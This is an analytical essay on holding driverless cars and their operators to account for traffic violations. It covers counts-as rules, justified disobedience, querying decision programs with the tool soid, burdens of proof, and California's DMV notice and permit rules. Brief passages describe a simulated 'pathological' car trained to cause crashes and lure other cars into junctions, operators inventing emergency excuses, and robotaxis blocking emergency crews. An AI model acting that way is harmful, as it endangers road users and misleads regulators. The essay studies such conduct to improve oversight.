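Exceptions are common. Under Spanish transplant regulations, signing form 32 counts as consenting to an organ donation, but signing it under threat does not. Grossi and Dignum therefore treat such rules as defaults, which hold unless a rule with higher priority overrides them. Unlike a mathematical proof, a verdict based on these rules can be overturned by a new fact, such as evidence that the donor was threatened.

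The same instability affects video evidence. Footage can show a car making a prohibited turn, but if a police officer had directed the car to turn just before the recording began, the turn might not have been a violation. A gap in the record can therefore weaken a finding of violation as well as a finding of compliance, if there is some reason to think the gap hides an exception.

### One stopped taxi under two sets of rules

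In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) applies counts-as rules to a simulated driverless taxi. The taxi learns by trial and error, and a program called the judge penalises it when an action leads to a violation. The judge identifies violations using models of the rules that different interested parties apply. Alcaraz calls these models avatars, and in the example they represent a taxi company and law enforcement.

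At 16:23 the taxi is in service and standing on a city road where a norm forbids stopping. There is a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free spaces. Both avatars include the norm against stopping, but different facts matter in each. For the company, the vehicle's being a taxi creates an exception, because taxis have to let customers in and out. For law enforcement, such a car park counts as a parking spot nearby, which cancels the exception.

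The judge combines the two parties' arguments into a graph that shows which arguments attack which. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments that stand defeat all of its attackers. Nothing attacks the argument about the car park, so it stands. It defeats the argument about taxis, the only one attacking the norm. The norm therefore applies, and because the taxi is stationary, the judge records a violation.

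Under Alcaraz's rules, small changes in the surroundings reverse this verdict:

| Change to the situation | What decides the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | The car park cancels the taxi exception | Violation |
| Only nine free spaces | The taxi exception applies | No violation |
| Car park 50 metres away | The taxi exception applies | No violation |
| Only nine free spaces, and the taxi is off duty | The company's own rules cancel the exception | Violation |

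The taxi does the same thing in all four rows, so an investigator could not distinguish the rows using only a record of its position and speed, however accurate. The investigator would also need to know about the car park and the taxi's working hours, and would need a rule that made those facts relevant.

Alcaraz notes that the parties can disagree even when they discuss the same norms and observations. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman, whom Alcaraz quotes, thought that such opponents disagree about which rule applies, what it is for and how to characterise the facts, and that they have not made an error of logic or calculation. If so, a theorem prover could not settle a dispute between the taxi company and the police, because each could submit a valid proof from its own rules.

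The example only illustrates the method. Alcaraz tested the system on small grids, and no traffic authority chose the figures of 40 metres and ten spaces. The system also takes as given whose interpretation should prevail, which is the hardest question. If two arguments attack each other, the judge follows a fixed ranking of the parties. If the ranking doesn't settle the conflict, the judge treats the norm as not applying, so the taxi gets the benefit of the doubt. Ranking the police above a taxi company on a question about stopping is easy to defend, but a ranking would be much harder to choose if the parties were a city and a state regulator.

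### Why legislators cannot settle every case in advance

Adopting every classification rule in advance would avoid many of these disputes, but the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that legislatures cannot do this because they cannot foresee every combination of facts. General terms have clear cases, but how they apply to unforeseen cases remains unsettled, which Hart called open texture. In his example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car.

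A word with open texture can be precise in every case so far and still be unclear in the next, which distinguishes it from an ordinarily vague word. "Driver" caused little trouble while every car had a person at the wheel. Then police in San Bruno stopped a car with nobody in it to ticket. Dutch traffic law requires "drivers" to keep to the right, but in an autonomous car the driver might be the person behind the wheel, the car itself or its manufacturer.

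Many Dutch traffic rules require judgement. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which presumably does not mean driving against the kerb. They may use the hard shoulder of a motorway only in an emergency, and they must not make unnecessary noise. At a yellow light they must stop, unless they are too close to do so reasonably. Even so, traffic law ought to be one of the easier areas of law to specify fully, because road users need concrete rules to coordinate quickly and safely, and the Dutch rules are fairly short and do not change often.

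An engineer could replace "reasonably" with a braking rate, but the verdict would then depend on the rate chosen, as it does for safe distance. Leaving reaction time aside, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 32 metres to stop if it brakes gently at 3 m/s², and about 12 metres if it brakes hard at 8 m/s². Suppose the light turns yellow when the car is 20 metres away and the car drives on. It has broken the rule if drivers must brake hard for a yellow light, but not if they need only brake gently.

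The Dutch Road Traffic Act also contains a very general norm, Article 5, which forbids behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions, and it creates an exception to the specific rules when following them would cause danger. A program that encoded every specific rule correctly would therefore still not capture the whole law, because Article 5 may override any of them.

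Dutch legislators settled many conflicts between rules in advance. For example, traffic signs take priority over general traffic rules, and a police officer's instructions take priority over both. But legislators did not foresee every conflict. Drivers who change lanes or pull out of an entrance must give way to all other traffic, which can conflict with the ordinary rules of priority. The statutes do not resolve this conflict, so the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide it.

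California also forbids driving slowly enough to block "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", unless the low speed is necessary for safe operation. Police stopped one of Google's self-driving cars under this law for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph on such roads for safety. Google and the police could have agreed on the car's exact speed and still disagreed about whether it broke the law. They would have had to settle whether a manufacturer's general caution about its own product made the low speed necessary.

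### What a verdict has to cite

If these arguments are right, a verdict must state which classification rule it relies on, so that the accused can challenge it. Grossi and colleagues similarly argue that the interpretive choices of people who design such systems should be "kept track of" so that anyone can trace a concrete rule back to the abstract norm. The case record that Slavkovik and colleagues propose omits classification, so the verdict would have to supply it.

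It must also state who had the authority to adopt the rule. A taxi company can decide what counts as lateness for its own staff, but not what counts as stopping for the police. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) also uses counts-as rules to describe this authority. For example, a government's vote for a rule change counts as enacting it. Someone who disputes a classification rule can therefore ask whether the right body adopted it by the right procedure.

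An institution can have the authority to adopt a rule and still adopt an unlawful one. King's framework includes institutions at several levels, where the higher ones place abstract limits on the concrete rules that the lower ones adopt. In one of his case studies, regulations on retaining data sit below a European directive, which sits below the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A telephone company could do exactly what the regulations required while the regulations violated the Charter. The EU's Court of Justice did strike down the directive in 2014. A city's definition of "nearby parking" could also be unlawful if a higher court found it unreasonable.

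The verdict also depends on the date, because institutions change their rules. If a city raised the distance within which parking counts as nearby from 40 metres to 60 in March, a taxi that stopped 50 metres from a half-empty car park would have broken the rules in April but not in February. King's framework records when each change takes effect. He hopes that formal reasoning will make judgments predictable, provided that lawmakers and judges share the same rules. That condition is hard to meet when the rules include classifications, and experiments have begun to measure how far interpreters agree on these.

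Alcaraz's design would make it hard to cite the interpretation. After training, the operator can remove the avatars from the taxi to keep each party's information private. Investigators could reconnect them after an accident to work out which norms applied, but Alcaraz thinks they should need a warrant, as they would to search a house. Secrecy may be reasonable for a company's commercial arrangements, but it is much harder to justify for a rule on which an authority bases a fine, because the accused needs to read the rule in order to challenge it.

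Open texture creates a different problem of fairness, because if nobody foresaw a case, the institution can adopt a classification rule only after the event, and the car's designers could not have programmed the car to follow it. Human drivers face the same uncertainty, but a manufacturer's guess applies to thousands of cars at once. Regulators therefore have good reason to publish interpretations early and to answer manufacturers' questions before deployment. There may also be reason for a milder sanction the first time a case arises.

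### Does this only move the vagueness?

A sceptic could reply that counts-as rules solve nothing, because whoever replaces the vague word "endanger" with rules about what counts as endangering leaves somebody else to interpret those rules. "Traceable" is clearer than "adequate", but people can still argue about whether a recorded phone call is traceable. Even the supposedly plain facts in Alcaraz's example involve interpretation, since "no traffic" describes a road with one other car nearby.

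The sceptic is right that the vagueness does not disappear. Each classification rule may contain terms that need further rules, and the process stops only when the parties reach terms they no longer dispute. But a written rule gives the parties something specific to argue about. The company can do little except deny a claim that its taxi stopped "unreasonably", but if the police cite a rule about car parks within 40 metres, it can measure the distance, count the free spaces, look up how the police treated other taxis, or ask the city to change the figure. Citing the rule also commits the police to applying it to the next taxi.

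Logic limits which translations an institution can adopt. Grossi and colleagues imagine a designer who declares that paying €10 counts as discriminating by citizenship. In their example, discriminating always leads the service to accept Dutch applicants and reject the others. The rule would therefore imply that the same €10 gets a Dutch applicant in and keeps a foreign applicant out, which makes no sense as a description of paying. A formal check can expose a mistake like this, but an institution has to choose whether the limit for nearby parking should be 30, 40 or 50 metres, because all three are logically consistent.

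The institutional view therefore conflicts less with mathematical proof than it first appears to. The Munich team's definition of "endangered" is a published classification rule, but no body with the authority to bind drivers and courts had adopted it. If the German legislature did, a checker's finding that a car had left too little distance would come much closer to a legal verdict, at least until a case arose that nobody had foreseen.

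Suppose a taxi stops on the road for a passenger in a wheelchair, who could not have crossed 40 metres of snow to reach the car park. Under law enforcement's rule, this is a violation. Because the rule is explicit, the company can see exactly where the rule goes wrong. It can ask the city to write an exception for future cases, or ask whoever decides this case to accept the snow and the wheelchair as a good reason for stopping.

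## The case for hearing reasons before imposing a sanction

A monitor that only detects violations would report the taxi that stopped for a wheelchair user in the same way as a taxi whose software had ignored the car park. But Slavkovik and colleagues argue that rules cannot fit every situation, so acting responsibly sometimes means breaking one. They cite Amika and Munindar Singh, who go further and argue that an agent has a duty to break a norm when following it would damage the value the norm exists to protect.

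### Two taxis at the same speed

Slavkovik and colleagues compare two driverless taxis that speed in a 50 km/h zone. One is in a hurry, on a dry, empty road with good visibility. The other has a passenger in a medical emergency. Slavkovik and colleagues would fine the first taxi and waive the fine for the second. But if both drive down the same street at 70 km/h, their records of position and speed will be identical, and a checker like the Munich one will correctly find that both broke the limit. The institution has to know about the passenger to tell the taxis apart.

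The emergency justifies the taxi's speeding less clearly than it seems to. The paper uses the philosopher Bernard Gert's test, which counts a violation as strongly justifiable if all impartial agents would publicly allow it, and weakly justifiable if only some would. It classes the taxi's speeding as strongly justifiable. Yet on a five-kilometre trip, driving at 70 km/h instead of 50 saves only 1 minute and 43 seconds. That could matter a great deal to a passenger who has stopped breathing, but hardly at all to one with a broken wrist. An impartial person might also ask why the taxi didn't call an ambulance. These doubts favour a hearing, where somebody can ask how ill the passenger was, over a blanket exception for emergencies.

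### Four kinds of disobedience

Slavkovik and colleagues use "disobedience" only for intentional violations. They distinguish four kinds by what the agent offers in its defence, whether it hides the violation, and whether it tries to avoid the sanction.

| Kind | Example | What the agent offers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A taxi speeds to arrive sooner | No justification | Sanction, and an audit that may improve monitoring |
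| Justified exception | A taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | A justification | Record the breach, but waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images to promote breast cancer self-examination | An explanation of why the rule should change | Sanction, and a record for whoever reviews the rules |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that he can afford the fines | Nothing | Sanction, and no say in reform |

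Unintentional violations are a separate category. If the agent has a valid excuse, the institution responds more mildly and may try to make the rule easier to find or understand.

Only a justification or an excuse can reduce the penalty, so a fleet operator would have a motive to invent one. Excuses are especially awkward for machines because an excuse for the car may not excuse the company. If snow hides a speed sign from the car's camera, the car could not have detected the limit, but the company could have given it a map that included the limit. Slavkovik and colleagues also mention the excuse that "everyone does it". A car that learned to drive by imitating people may speed because they do, but the company chose the training data. An institution would therefore have to consider the company's responsibility separately.

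### From the event to the response

The proposed procedure has three stages: monitoring, assessment and dispatch. It separates the norms, which define a breach, from an enforcement policy, which determines the sanctions and which reasons the institution accepts. For example, a city can waive a speeding fine for an emergency without changing the speed limit. Its records would show both the breach and the waiver, so it could later count such exceptions.

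In the monitoring stage, the institution works out which norms apply in the circumstances, resolves any conflicts between them, and lists the breaches. If there are none, it closes the case. If information is missing or inconsistent, it tries to complete the record before going any further. It waives the sanction as a justified exception only when four conditions hold:

breach ∧ justification offered ∧ justification validated ∧ policy permits a waiver

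The assessment stage sorts the remaining breaches. A case that does not meet the tests for an unintentional violation, civil disobedience or trolling becomes a direct violation by default. Dispatch then sends each case to the matching response. If new evidence changes the classification, the institution records the change openly and keeps the old entry.

The hurried taxi might explain that it wanted to arrive sooner. This explanation is clear and may be true, but it does not excuse the breach, so the case ends as a direct violation. The emergency taxi offers a justification, which the institution has to validate. At a minimum, the justification must be relevant to the breach, consistent with the recorded account, and not contradicted by reliable evidence.

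That minimum is too low for a company with money at stake. If the hurried taxi's operator claimed that the passenger had felt faint, the claim would be relevant and consistent, and there might be no reliable evidence either way. The test also does not require the reason to have made any difference. A taxi that speeds on every trip would pass whenever it happened to carry a sick passenger. Perhaps it should not be fined for those trips, but a regulator deciding whether to leave the fleet on the road needs to know that the taxi would have sped anyway.

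The paper reports no experiment. Slavkovik and colleagues explain that a toy system in a narrow domain would have taught them no more about the proposal's weaknesses than conceptual analysis did. They also assume that the institution is infallible and leave appeals to future work. This is a serious omission from a proposal about hearing reasons, because a real institution will sometimes reject a good reason.

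### A small version that runs

Sartor and colleagues had already built a program that separates detecting a violation from judging it. They wrote rules 170 to 183 of the Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can translate into the logic programming language Prolog. Rule 171, for example, requires drivers to stop behind the line at a junction with a stop sign and wait for a safe gap. In the program, these requirements become conditions that a vehicle must meet before it "can" (has permission to) enter the junction.

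The vehicles move in NetLogo, a program for simulating many agents at once. NetLogo applies the physical constraints (two cars cannot occupy the same space, for example), and Prolog applies the law. With the Prolog rules switched off, the vehicles still drive and avoid each other, but they no longer check whether they have permission.

Monitors play the role of police officers or traffic cameras, and each can use only what is visible from its own section of road. A monitor records a potential violation when a vehicle fails to stop at a red light. A validator then checks whether the vehicle had permission to enter. If it did not, the violation is punishable. In Britain, the penalty for ignoring a traffic sign is £100 and three points on the driver's licence. In the test case, a car and an ambulance both drive through a red light. The monitor flags both, but the validator finds only the car's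 violation punishable.

The simulation shows that a vehicle choosing what to do and a validator judging it afterwards can use the same written rules. It does not measure how often validators reach the right answer, and it assumes that sensor readings are correct. The monitor's rule is also crude, because it would flag a car that is still braking towards the line unless the monitor observes only the junction itself. The validator would not clear that car, because the car has no permission to enter.

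A bigger limitation is that the validator checks the vehicle's status but not the reason for crossing. In the example, an ambulance returning from lunch could cross on red, but a taxi taking a dying passenger to hospital could not. Sartor and colleagues mention that a speeding driver might avoid a penalty by explaining that there was a medical emergency, but their example does not cover this. An authority can look up in a register whether a vehicle is an ambulance, but it needs evidence about the particular trip to find out whether there was a good reason for a taxi to cross.

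### How to prove a machine's reason

A log that records decisions as they are made, like the one in the Highway Code simulation, is good evidence against an invented excuse if nobody has altered it. If a taxi's log has no sign of a medical emergency until after the police complained, the operator will struggle to show that the emergency made the taxi speed.

A log could also record how much weight the agent gave to competing reasons. Slavkovik and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between obeying a ban on explicit images and breaking it in public. The agent gives each consideration one weight for supporting an option and a separate weight for opposing the other. The weights against obeying total 5 and those for it total 4, so the agent has to disobey. If the risk of losing the account had added one point for obeying, the totals would have been equal and obeying would also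 have been acceptable. An investigator with this log could see how close the decision was. However, the weights are made up for illustration, and a learned driving network does not normally produce anything like them.

Even an accurate log may not establish why the taxi sped up. Suppose it shows the passenger reporting chest pain at 14:02 and the taxi speeding up at 14:03. The taxi might have sped up even without the report, because the road had cleared.

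An explanation written afterwards is weaker evidence, since whoever writes it already knows what the taxi is accused of. Someone can still check whether the explanation would be a valid legal reason. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* does this for automated welfare decisions. It treats agencies' explanations to applicants as legal justifications that the applicants can contest, and uses a language model to encode the statute's eligibility rules. Checking an explanation against the statute can expose a reason that the law does not recognise, but not a legally valid reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

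Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, propose to question the decision program itself. Their tool, soid, lets an investigator ask what the program did, what it might have done in other circumstances, and what it would have done in all of them. Let x₀ be the inputs that the program actually received, A(x) its decision on inputs x, and b some behaviour, such as entering a junction. The two hypothetical questions are then:

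- might: is A(x) = b for *some* x in the scenario other than x₀?
- would: is A(x) = b for *every* x in the scenario other than x₀?

The investigator finds the critical moment in the log and then changes one or more inputs, for instance by letting another car's turn signal take any value. The tool works out every path the program could follow on those inputs, a technique called symbolic execution, and turns the paths into a logical formula. An automated solver then either proves the answer for the whole scenario or returns a specific case that settles the question. Ordinary testing tries only a sample of cases, so it could miss the one that matters.

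### Three cars with the same crash

Judson and colleagues tried this on a simulated crash at a crossroads. The car under investigation does not have the right of way, but it enters the junction because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on and they collide. The team trained three versions of the driving software: a "standard" car penalised heavily for crashing but also rewarded for speed, an "impatient" car rewarded only for speed, and a "pathological" car rewarded mostly for causing crashes.

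All three crashed in the same way. A verbal explanation would not separate the standard car from the pathological one, because both would explain that going straight on would probably not cause a crash and would bring them closer to their goal. The answers from soid did separate them:

| Question about the car | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it decide to move? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
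| Would it have moved whatever the other car was signalling? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would it have moved whatever the signal was, and wherever the other car was within a given range? | No | Yes | No |

The standard car would have waited if the other car had signalled differently, which fits an ordinary misjudgement. The impatient car would have gone regardless. The pathological car would sometimes have waited, which fits the team's suspicion that such a car might hold back to lure another into the junction, perhaps for insurance fraud. Questions about the signal took about eight seconds to answer. Those that also varied the other car's position took two to five minutes, because the tool had to handle a continuous range of values.

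The same method could supply the test missing from Slavkovik and colleagues' validation. An investigator could keep the road, traffic and destination the same, remove the medical emergency from the taxi's inputs, and check whether the taxi would still have sped. If so, the emergency did not cause the speeding.

In a second test case, a program classified people's health risk from their body mass index. The program was written for kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches. For someone who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall, the index should be about 36, but the program would calculate 0.05. The tool confirmed in under a second that the program had classified one such person as low risk, and in about four seconds that some other weight would have made the result high risk. If the cut-off were 30, for example, a person of that height would have to weigh 147,000 pounds, from which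 an investigator could infer that the units were wrong. Checking only the classification model would have missed the error, because the model was correct and the fault was in the code that prepared its inputs.

The method proposed by Judson and colleagues assumes that the investigator has the real log and the program that was running at the time, and that the program always gives the same output for the same inputs. Their claim that a car, unlike a human witness, cannot lie is true only if the log and program are the real ones. They leave deep neural networks, on which many modern agents rely, to future work. The method is therefore not ready for questioning a typical robotaxi.

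Knowing how a car behaves does not settle whether its behaviour was justified, so somebody still has to hear what the circumstances were. *soid*, a 2024 follow-up by Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, describes how lawyers and other non-programmers can use the tool's menus to ask questions about a car's behaviour. It also points out that reckless-looking driving could be the right choice in urgent circumstances, if entering the junction slowly would cause more harm than a minor crash.

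### Who has to prove the exception?

Some cases will remain unclear, and the outcome will then depend on who had to prove what. Lawyers distinguish the burden of production from the burden of persuasion. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) describes the burden of production as the need to provide evidence. The burden of persuasion is the need to provide an argument that outweighs the counterarguments by as much as the standard of proof requires. If the party with the burden of persuasion leaves the matter in doubt, its argument fails.

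According to *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017), a party seeking to establish liability in a civil case needs a credible argument that there was no justification, while in a criminal case that party has the burden of persuasion on this point. Suppose a taxi's passenger pressed the help button just before the taxi sped up, then walked into a restaurant at the end of the trip. The walk supports a credible argument that there was no emergency. That might be enough in a civil case but probably not in a criminal one, because people sometimes recover quickly from a frightening pain.

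Developers of legal reasoning software also have to settle this question. *PYTHEN* (2026), a Python framework, represents a rule's conditions and exceptions explicitly, which makes it easier to see what each side would have to prove. Programmers can also assign the burden of proof without noticing. In the Highway Code simulation, a violation is punishable if "it is not the case that" the vehicle had permission. Prolog ordinarily treats a statement it cannot derive as false, so the lack of a record that the vehicle was an ambulance, or that it had stopped, would count against the vehicle.

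A good argument for putting at least the burden of production on the company is that it has the cabin recordings, the logs and the software, while an authority would find it very hard to prove that nobody in the taxi was ill. But the company cannot demand a passenger's medical records, so a fair rule might require it to produce only what the taxi could have recorded, such as a call to the emergency services or a change of route towards a hospital. The authority would then have to rebut that evidence.

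A rough calculation shows why some such evidence is necessary. Suppose a taxi fleet speeds on 1,000 trips, five of them real emergencies. The operator claims an emergency on those five and on 45 others, so only 10% of its claims are true. Suppose the authority accepts a claim only if the taxi drove to a hospital, which it did in four of the real emergencies and on one of the 45 other trips. Then 80% of the accepted claims are true, but the authority fines the operator for one real emergency.

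### Building agents that cannot break the rules

An engineer could avoid the need for a hearing by capping the taxi's speed at the limit. Prakken (2016) describes this approach, called regimentation, as the conventional solution for machines that are not autonomous, and notes that some researchers have proposed a similar approach for autonomous ones. With the cap in place, an operator cannot invent an emergency to excuse speeding, and nobody has to collect cabin recordings or work out what a network would have done.

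*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) and *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) both point out that regimentation reduces the agent's autonomy, which is the usual objection to it. Autonomy matters for people, but an autonomous taxi does not seem to lose anything by being unable to speed. Sartor and colleagues also observe that designers have to settle an autonomous vehicle's general rules when they build it. A regulator could therefore hear the reasons for an exception once, before deployment, instead of after every trip.

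The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, provides a further argument in the case of software agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. Agency law assumes that human agents have their own duty to obey the law. Without that duty, an employer could profit from harm its agents cause to others. If a company could not lawfully tell a human driver to speed, it should not be able to get the benefit of speeding by using software instead.

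A rule against illegal actions differs from a cap on speed because the law may accept a justification for speeding. If a medical emergency counts as one, a taxi that speeds to hospital may have acted lawfully even though it exceeded the limit. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses designing AI systems to use accepted methods of legal reasoning, so that they follow the spirit of the law as well as its letter. An agent that did this well could refuse every unlawful action and still break a speed limit. Somebody would then have to check its reasoning, so a hearing would still be needed.

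A strict cap would also sometimes cause harm. King gives the example of someone who needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. Similarly, a car that cannot cross a red light may trap an ambulance behind it. Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* treats exceptions and conflicts between rules as part of that problem. A designer could not remove either by making the rules unbreakable.

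Conflicting norms can make full regimentation impossible. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* writes Viol(M, n) for the set of paths through a system M that violate the norm n. Regimenting the norm makes those paths unavailable. If every path open to a car violates either n₁ or n₂, then

Viol(M, n₁) ∪ Viol(M, n₂) = all available paths

and regimenting both norms leaves the car with no permitted path. The car that had to collide or cross a double solid line was in this position. It was going to keep moving whatever its software allowed, so the designers had to decide which norm should give way, and the company should have to defend that choice.

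Slavkovik and colleagues add that an institution can learn from violations that its rules are bad. They warn that institutions are tempted to regiment people's behaviour once it moves online, where constraints are easy to impose, and that this can violate basic rights. The argument is strong for human activists but weaker for taxis, because a taxi could obey the limit and log each time it delayed an emergency trip, and the city could use the log to reconsider the rule.

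Designers can regiment some violations and hear reasons for the rest. For example, a city could require that taxis be unable to exceed 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. This would prevent the most dangerous speeds, whatever excuse the operator offered, and the city would need to hear reasons only for speeds between 50 and 70 km/h.

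## The case for holding the company to account on ordinary evidence

A city has to learn that a driverless taxi sped before it can ask why. In California, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule fills in a form, and the DMV takes the matter up with the manufacturer. The DMV can act without anyone translating the rule into logic or reconstructing why the car broke it. The officer's report is enough to start the process because the company needs a DMV permit to operate and has to answer the DMV's questions to keep it.

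### What the officer writes down

The procedure comes from AB 1777, which California enacted in September 2024, and from DMV rules of 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the rules for autonomous vehicles in regular service, requires an officer's notice to identify the alleged violation, its date, time and location, and the car's number plate. The officer must also confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged.

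If the officer stops the car, she leaves the notice with the registration papers or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The company then has 72 hours from receipt to send it to the DMV. The deadline is 24 hours if the officer asks for a priority review, which she can do when the driving seemed to put others in danger. If she sees a violation but doesn't stop the car, she has 72 hours to send copies to both the company and the DMV.

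After a traffic stop, therefore, the DMV normally learns of an alleged violation from the company itself, which passes on the police notice. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, warns that police have no clear way to check whether a company has done so. Breaking the reporting rules is a ground for suspending a company's permit, but somebody would first have to discover that a notice was missing. The DMV could fix this cheaply by having officers send it a copy of every notice.

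Officers may also struggle to confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged, a problem San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), raised while the rules were still a draft. If somebody is in the driver's seat, the officer has to decide whether to report the manufacturer or ticket the driver. An indicator inside the cabin shows whether the system is on at the time of the stop, but the driver may have switched it on or off since the violation. SFMTA objected when the DMV dropped an earlier draft's requirement for an indicator that officers could read from outside the car.

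Even an empty driver's seat does not show whether the car was driving itself, because the rules allow remote drivers, who drive a car in real time from somewhere else. If a remote driver had made the illegal U-turn in San Bruno, the officers would have seen the same thing and would have had to ask the company who was driving.

### When the notices began

Officers could issue notices from 1 July 2026, as the DMV and the press say, not from 1 January, the date in the committee's briefing. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), the section on notices has no effect until the DMV issues regulations about them. The DMV finalised those regulations on 28 April 2026, and they allow notices from 1 July. The San Bruno turn happened nine months before that, so officers could not have issued a notice for it.

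### What the DMV can ask for

After a notice, the DMV may require the company to hand over technical information about the car's sensors, its speed and acceleration, the braking and steering commands the system issued, and camera footage marked with the objects it was tracking. The DMV may also require audio and video of the traffic stop, from its beginning until the company receives the notice.

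By the time a stop begins, however, the violation is usually over. Much of the rest of the list repeats the DMV's rule on crash reports almost word for word, including plots of the distance to objects "in the collision path", which an illegal U-turn on an empty street doesn't have. The list is not exhaustive, so the DMV can still ask for footage of the turn, but the company may no longer have it. The rules require each car to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, and that data must be kept for three years. They don't require the same for a violation that ends without a collision.

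The DMV also has a broader power to question the company after a notice, or after a credible report from the public or on a public platform, so a passer-by's video could be enough. The DMV can ask the company to identify every incident of the same type, the software version each car was running, and what it has done to prevent a repeat. If this power had existed in September 2025, the DMV could have asked Waymo how many other cars had made the same turn and whether they were all running the same version.

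California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes such requests as a control for use after the department has granted a permit. The company need only make "a good faith effort" to respond within a reasonable time, but the department can suspend the permit if the company fails to respond or gives misleading information.

### From a notice to a restricted permit

A DMV spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the agency reviews each notice, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must correct. If the company cannot fix the problem, or its cars keep breaking the rules, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit.

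Before April 2026, the DMV could formally act only by suspending or revoking a permit. In August 2023, robotaxis run by Cruise blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to stop the company operating, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The DMV can now impose such a cut, limit where, when and in what weather the cars drive, or require a test driver or support staff on board. To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data describing how it has dealt with the problem.

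The procedure depends on how urgent the danger is:

| | Ordinary order | Immediate order |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a ground | Unreasonable risk of accident or injury | Imminent hazard, or misrepresenting safety information |
| Warning | 30 days in writing | None |
| Deadline for requesting a hearing | 10 days, for a hearing before the order takes effect | 5 days |
| Timing of the hearing | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request, with the order already in force |

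To act against the company's permit, the DMV would normally have to find that the company's cars pose an unreasonable risk. A traffic violation is not itself on the list of grounds, but it would be evidence for that finding. A car that rolled slowly through a stop sign on an empty street might have broken the law without giving the DMV a reason to act against the permit.

The ordinary ground also appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to the risk from a company's "testing" of autonomous vehicles, although these rules cover vehicles in regular service. The corresponding ground for an immediate order refers to deployment. A lawyer for a suspended company would probably notice the difference and might use it to challenge the suspension.

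### What a notice does not do

The committee observed that the rules attach no penalty to a notice and leave it unclear what the DMV will do when it receives one. A human driver who made the same turn would have to pay a fine, and could lose her licence after enough violations.

A notice does not prove anything either. Under section 38752, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), it creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest whether the violation happened and what kind it was. But neither the statute nor the rules provide a hearing for contesting the notice. A company gets a hearing only if the DMV acts against its permit, and the DMV's director or a staff member the director appoints hears the case.

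The rules also don't state a standard of proof. "Unreasonable risk" and "imminent hazard" describe how dangerous the cars must be, but not how sure the DMV must be of the danger. Two officials could agree that there is a 60% chance of a serious software fault and still disagree about whether to restrict the fleet.

According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, an earlier version of AB 1777 would have required the DMV to send the manufacturer its rationale and the evidence for its decision. The enacted law does not require this, which is unfortunate, because if the DMV published an explanation of why a particular manoeuvre counted as a violation, other companies could program their cars accordingly. The current rules require the DMV to make findings only after a hearing.

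Under the rules, a company must certify that its driving system is designed to obey traffic law except where breaking it is necessary for the safety of passengers or other road users. A car that crosses a double solid line to avoid a collision fits this exception, and a taxi that speeds because its passenger has stopped breathing probably does too. The officer does not have to record such reasons on the notice, so the company would have to raise them during the DMV's review.

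### Fines for blocking emergency crews

In October 2026 California added a financial penalty for robotaxi companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reported in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*. The law, SB 1246, allows local penalties of up to $10,000 and applies from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

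This rule is much easier to check than a ban on "endangering" people. A fire crew needs to show where the car was and record two times, and a dispatcher's log might be enough for both. But the precise threshold excludes a car that blocks an ambulance for 29 minutes, even though two minutes can matter a great deal to the person waiting for it. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and the company left one emergency dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes.

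### Why the company should answer for the car

The best argument for sanctioning the company is that nobody else can change how the car drives. The DMV's spokesperson called the manufacturer "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". Fining a passenger would not prevent another illegal U-turn, and the car has no money to pay a fine. Correcting the software can also improve every car in the fleet, while a ticket to a human driver may improve only that person's driving.

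This argument holds even if the company was not careless. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That may be the company, because it decides how long to test the software and when to release it. The company also holds most of the evidence, so making it responsible gives it a reason to find out what went wrong. Because the argument does not show that the company was at fault, a restriction that lasts until the company fixes the problem is easier to justify than a punishment that implies guilt.

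The argument is weaker if several companies control the car. A carmaker might buy its driving software from one supplier and its maps from another. California law defines the manufacturer as whoever built the car with the autonomous technology or installed the technology later. The DMV had proposed testing-permit rules that would also make a manufacturer's affiliates answerable, but it removed the affiliates after the industry complained that responsibility was unclear. Making one company answerable does stop companies from blaming each other in front of the regulator, and the manufacturer can use its contracts to recover money from a supplier whose software was at fault.

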